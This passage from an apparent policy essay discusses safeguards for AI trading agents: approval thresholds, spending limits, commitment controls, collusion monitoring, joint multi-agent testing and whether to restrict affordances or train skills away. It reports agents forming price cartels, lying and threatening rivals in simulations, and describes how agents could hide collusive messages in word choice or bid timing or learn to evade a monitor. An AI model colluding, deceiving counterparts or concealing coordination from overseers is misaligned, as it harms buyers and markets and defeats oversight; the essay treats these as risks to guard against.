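Reid and colleagues recommend human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value deal. An agent's owner usually cannot undo such a deal without the other side's cooperation or a court's intervention. Approval can take little effort. If both sides had approved each of the 186 deals in Anthropic's office market, the 69 participants would have made about five decisions each in a week. An agent that buys thousands of parts a day would need a minimum deal value above which approval is required, or its owner would soon approve every deal without reading it.

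Approval would catch an unwanted purchase, such as a second identical snowboard, more reliably than a poor price, which participants in the office market seemed not to notice. Liang and Xu's automatic profit check could help. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), three models negotiated catering contracts with one another and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts, but accepted terms that left them worse off 15.1% of the time. They also often settled after passing over a better proposal, which a check of earlier offers could catch. Such checks would be least reliable when a contract's value is hard to predict. In one very unpredictable setting, only three of the nine pairings reached mutually beneficial results.

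Spending limits cap the damage when approval fails. They work best if the other party does not know them, because a seller who learns the limit may charge up to it. They do little about a selling agent that joins a cartel, since fixing prices requires no spending.

Safeguards on commitment can weaken the promises that make trade possible. Reid and colleagues propose both cancellation periods and commitment devices such as smart contracts, but a buyer who can cancel for a day is not bound until the day is over. A marketplace could avoid some of this problem by controlling which commitments agents can make. For example, it could hold a payment and release it on delivery, but offer no way to register a penalty for refusing a demand. Agents could then make many useful promises binding, but not most threats, however skilled they were.

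For coordination, Reid and colleagues recommend restricting agents to monitored channels. Logs help against explicit collusion, but sellers who watch each other's prices leave no messages to find. Agents may also hide messages in their choice of words or the timing of their bids. Anderson warns that training agents against a monitor could teach them to hide their collusion, so developers should use logs to detect collusion and not to reward or penalize agents. He also recommends a monitor from a different model family, because similar models may fail in the same way at the same time. Access to the logs also needs limits, since the logs may contain the lowest price an owner would accept.

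Joint testing puts agents from different developers or owners into one simulated environment before they interact in a real one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026), based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, calls for such tests to cover conflict, collusion and adversarial influence. It also recommends continuous monitoring and automatic containment, because people may react too slowly once agents are in use. Developers are still far from testing this thoroughly. Anderson finds only two sets of multi-agent evaluations in system cards: some basic ones for Claude Opus 5, and the Vending-Bench Arena.

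Testing every combination of models is impossible in practice. Twenty models make 190 pairs but 15,504 groups of five, and each group needs repeated runs. Reid and colleagues say researchers therefore simplify their simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what they test and what happens in use. Developers could concentrate on the agents most likely to meet, such as the most popular shopping agents and the agents of the largest sellers.

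### Restrict the powers or train the skill away?

Restricting affordances is usually the better choice when the developer or a marketplace controls the agent's environment. They can change a spending limit in minutes and apply it to one use, leaving the same model free to schedule patients or mediate disputes. Training the skill away affects every use, but it also works in a copy that someone runs without any limits, at least until that person trains the skill back in.

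Training can target propensity instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends fine-tuning for pro-social cooperation while reducing collusion, coercion and deception. A paired test would show whether this worked. If it worked for Model Y, the gain would stay near 18 in the harmless task but fall to about 2 in the harmful one. If both gains fell together, the training would have removed the skill.

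Experience with Claude suggests that this balance is hard to strike. According to Anderson, Anthropic trained some models to withstand adversarial agents, and these models then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic blamed this training along with some business-specific training, and left both out for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still formed some price cartels in Andon Labs' simulations, so Anderson's report that the behaviour disappeared is too strong. Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

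An agent unprepared for hostile counterparts may also be easier to cheat, and its user bears the loss. If a shop spends $1 million a year through an agent and weaker bargaining raises the prices it pays by 2%, the shop loses $20,000 a year to suppliers whose agents are as skilled as before. Users would have good reason to switch to a developer whose agents had kept the skill, so one developer's restraint might do little to reduce exploitation across the market.

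Reid and colleagues describe the same problem with shared resources such as water. An organisation that tells its agents to use less soon loses out to others that take more, so they argue that shared rules have to enforce restraint. Limits on affordances can also put users at a disadvantage. A buyer whose agent needs approval may miss a ten-minute offer that a rival's agent accepts immediately. If the marketplace instead makes every purchase over $1,000 binding only after an hour, no buyer gains by skipping approval, and all have time to notice a bad deal.
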